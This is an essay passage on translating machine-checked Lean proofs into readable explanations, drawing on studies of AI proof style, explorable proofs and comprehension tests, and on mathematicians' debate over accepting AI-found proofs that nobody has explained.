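Each "have" introduces an intermediate fact, and the tactics after "by" prove it. The tactic "rw" replaces an expression with an equal one, and "ring" multiplies out both sides and compares them. A literal translation would be:

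1. Let n and p be integers with p = n(n + 3).
2. Replace p with n(n + 3) and multiply out. This shows that (n + 1)(n + 2) = p + 2.
3. Replace p + 2 with (n + 1)(n + 2), replace p with n(n + 3), and multiply out. This shows that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) = p(p + 2).
4. Multiply out to show that p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².
5. By steps 3 and 4, the original expression equals (p + 1)².

An explanation might read:

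> The outer two numbers have the same sum as the inner two, so the products of the two pairs always differ by the same amount, which is 2. If m is the number midway between the products, they are m − 1 and m + 1, and (m − 1)(m + 1) + 1 = m². We add 1 because it is the square of half the gap between the products.

Someone who has read only the literal version can confirm the theorem, but someone who has understood the explanation can also work out what to add when the numbers are two apart. For 1, 3, 5 and 7, the product of the outer pair is 7 and the product of the inner pair is 15. Half the gap between them is 4, so we add 4², and 7 × 15 + 16 = 121 = 11².

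At the 2025 International Natural Language Generation Conference, researchers presented a two-stage method. A language model first puts each formal step into words, much as in the literal version above, then summarises the steps and chooses what to leave out. A summary of this proof might be: "Writing p for n(n + 3), the product is p(p + 2), and adding 1 makes it (p + 1)²." This is much easier to read, and a reader comfortable with algebra can supply the missing steps.

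A weaker reader may need a step that the summary omits. In Kim and Lee's decoupled game, for example, the translator left out the one addition that readers needed to check.

Summarising also can't supply an idea that the formal proof lacks. The Lean proof above uses the two pairs but doesn't include the fact that their sums are equal. Lean would even accept a proof with no intermediate facts, in which "ring" multiplies everything out at once. Readers could learn only that the algebra works from a summary of that proof.

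A good translator therefore has to add ideas as well as remove steps, and Lean has not checked those additions. One safeguard is to formalise them too. The remark about half the gap corresponds to the more general theorem that adding r⁴ to the product of four numbers spaced r apart gives a perfect square. Lean can check this as easily as the original.

Long proofs are much harder to translate. The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains about 76,000 lines of code. At twenty words a line, a literal translation would be about 1.5 million words long.

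### What a translation inherits from an AI proof

A prose version that keeps the structure of a model's proof may be hard to learn from, because models tend to build proofs differently from people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The researchers compared these proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

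About 68% of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed Euclid's argument but cited its steps in finer or coarser detail. About 27% used a different argument. Around 40% of the model's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

Li and colleagues also measured citation distance, or how many places back in the book a cited item lies. If proposition 200 cites proposition 150, the distance is 50. The average was 111.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.3 for Euclid. Some of the gap arises because the model often stated assumptions that Euclid left implicit, and these lie near the beginning of the book or of its parts. But the model also cited items further back when the researchers counted only citations of other propositions.

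Euclid proves one proposition about ratios from three earlier theorems. The AI proof cites none of them and works from the definition of equal ratios instead. In the AI proofs that took a different route from Euclid's, nearly half of the items that only the model cited were ones that Euclid's own citations ultimately depended on. The model often worked from the material used to prove a theorem instead of using the theorem itself.

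Li and colleagues expect this to make proofs harder to read, but they did not test this with readers. Proofs with more explicit assumptions may be easier to check. But named theorems help readers learn, because they let readers treat several steps as one and connect the proof to what they already know.

Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference. A translator might do better by looking for chains of steps that reproduce a known theorem, then citing the theorem.

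### Prose linked to steps that readers can run

A translator can also keep the formal proof available behind the prose. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, built a system that does this in four stages:

1. A model converts a written proof into Lean, keeping the same order and the same names for variables.
2. A second model links each sentence to the corresponding part of the Lean proof.
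3. The system compares successive proof states to find which earlier facts each step uses.
4. It runs the proof on numbers chosen by the reader and displays the results beside each step.

One theorem states that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The proof uses the factorisation x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). A reader who wonders why x must be greater than 2 can set x to 2, which gives 3, a prime. The system then marks where the proof fails. The first factor is now 1, so the factorisation no longer shows that the number is composite.

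Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the system on 16 computer science students. Each student spent 15 minutes on two related theorems with the explorable version and 15 minutes on another two with ordinary written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory and put the scrambled steps of a proof in order.

| Measure | Explorable proofs | Written proofs and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
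| Average correctness of answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps placed in the correct position | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Pairs of steps in the correct order | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The difference in correctness was statistically significant (p = .001), but the other two differences were not. Answers to one question, on how to generalise the theorem about four consecutive numbers, showed the kind of difference that a transfer test should detect. A student who had used explorable proofs and got a typical score wrote that the added constant must change with the spacing. A student who had used the chatbot and got a typical score still treated the constant as 1.

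An instructor who did not know which tool each student had used also compared the students' descriptions of the proofs. The instructor preferred descriptions written after using explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90.0% for the other. But the instructor gave precise notation as the reason for one choice, so the preference may partly reflect style.

The experiment was small, and one grader, who did not know which tool each student had used, scored correctness. The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the worked numbers, the links between steps, or something else. The theorems were all true and the proofs sound, so the students never had to catch a false claim. Some of the proofs took several attempts and human review to prepare, and the method so far suits only fairly simple undergraduate proofs.

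Students preferred the explorable version by 13 to 3, and in this case their preference matched their results. But Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that students also liked e-Proofs, an earlier project that used videos to show how the lines of a proof depended on one another, even though it did not measurably improve their comprehension.

### Comprehension tests as a training target

The questions in this experiment drew on Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues' 2012 model for testing proof comprehension, which covers seven kinds of understanding. The examples below apply them to the theorem about four consecutive numbers.

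| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Is 26 a perfect square? |
| Role of a statement | Does the proof establish that p = n(n + 3), or just define p that way? |
| Justification | Why does (n + 1)(n + 2) equal p + 2? |
| Main idea | How would you summarise the proof in two sentences? |
| Structure | What does the fact that p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)² contribute? |
| Transfer | What should we add if the numbers are two apart? |
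| Examples | How does each step work when n is 2? |

The first three concern individual statements, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. A developer could reward an explanation according to how much better a proxy reader who has seen it answers such questions than a reader who saw only the formal proof.

This reward would have an unusual advantage in formal mathematics. Lean could supply many of the answers, and on those questions the writer couldn't earn a reward by teaching its own mistakes. The dependencies between steps come from the formal proof, and the values in an example come from running it. Transfer could be tested with questions about whether variations on the theorem are true, and about half of the variations should be false. For example, adding 16 to the product of four whole numbers spaced two apart always gives a perfect square, but adding 1 doesn't always, since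 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 is 106.

Some questions would still need a judge. Lean can't check whether a two-sentence summary captures the main idea, and training on a judge's opinion of summaries would bring back the problems of approval training. Variations on a research-level theorem may also be open problems that neither Lean nor a judge can settle.

The choice of questions matters too. A developer who tested only whether students could order the steps would have concluded that explorable proofs were no better than a chatbot.

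### When prose is too smooth

Training a model to write more readable proofs could also go too far, since exposition can be over-optimised like any other measure, as Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Current AI writing has nearly flawless grammar but often dwells on trivial steps and passes quickly over the most interesting ones. Tao expects it to improve considerably if models become as capable at research as many people predict. But a model might then make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

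People who write proofs usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this natural friction and distinguishes it from artificial friction, such as typos and disorganised writing. Natural friction shows readers where to slow down. If a model removes both, the proof may be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

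Tao's main example is reading Jean Bourgain's papers as a young mathematician. Tao found them frustrating but came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by working through them, and eventually sought them out. This does not show that a clearer paper would have taught Tao less, and other readers may have given up. But the argument fits the finding that students overrated how much they had learned from polished lectures.

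Developers could look for evidence of real difficulty, such as the steps that proxy readers most often get wrong, and require the model to warn readers about those steps and spend more words on them. Rewarding apologetic remarks themselves would be a mistake, because the model could put them anywhere. Tao also thinks authors help readers by describing their false starts, which current models rarely reveal. A record of failed attempts at the formal proof could provide some of that information.

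### Whether acceptance should wait for an explanation

Some mathematicians think a proof should be explainable as well as correct. Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified".

Others made similar complaints after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a responsibility to explain it and to identify which steps required new ideas.

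The argument for accepting such proofs sooner is that a theorem is true whether or not anyone has explained it. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they were fully confident in the Riemann proof and looked forward to explanations of its ideas. Fukui calls the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it an "understanding debt", which mathematicians need to close so they can apply the proof's methods to other problems, not to establish that the theorem is true.

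In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) is less gloomy than many colleagues. Calegari calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written" and notes that some are wrong, but argues that mathematicians should focus on what they control, such as hiring, publishing and training students.

Waiting would also make less sense if models could soon explain proofs as well as they find them. Tao describes a test that gives some evidence of progress. Experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition, and for seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. But the experts' approval of the writing does not show how much other readers would learn from it. Fukui accepts that AI may write an excellent account of the Riemann proof, but would consider the proof understood only when people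 can use its ideas.

Mathematicians are trying to make explanation a larger part of their work. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's papers. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit similar to that for a new proof. Awarding such credit would require some way to judge explanations, and comprehension tests could show whether readers had learned from them.

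The two sides disagree more about whether to publish and reward a checked proof than about whether to believe it. A checked proof may be enough for an overseer to rely on a particular result. For instance, if the shop's developers proved in Lean that every retry carries the same identifier as the attempt it repeats, a reviewer could trust that property without reading the code. But someone would first have to know that this was the right property to prove.
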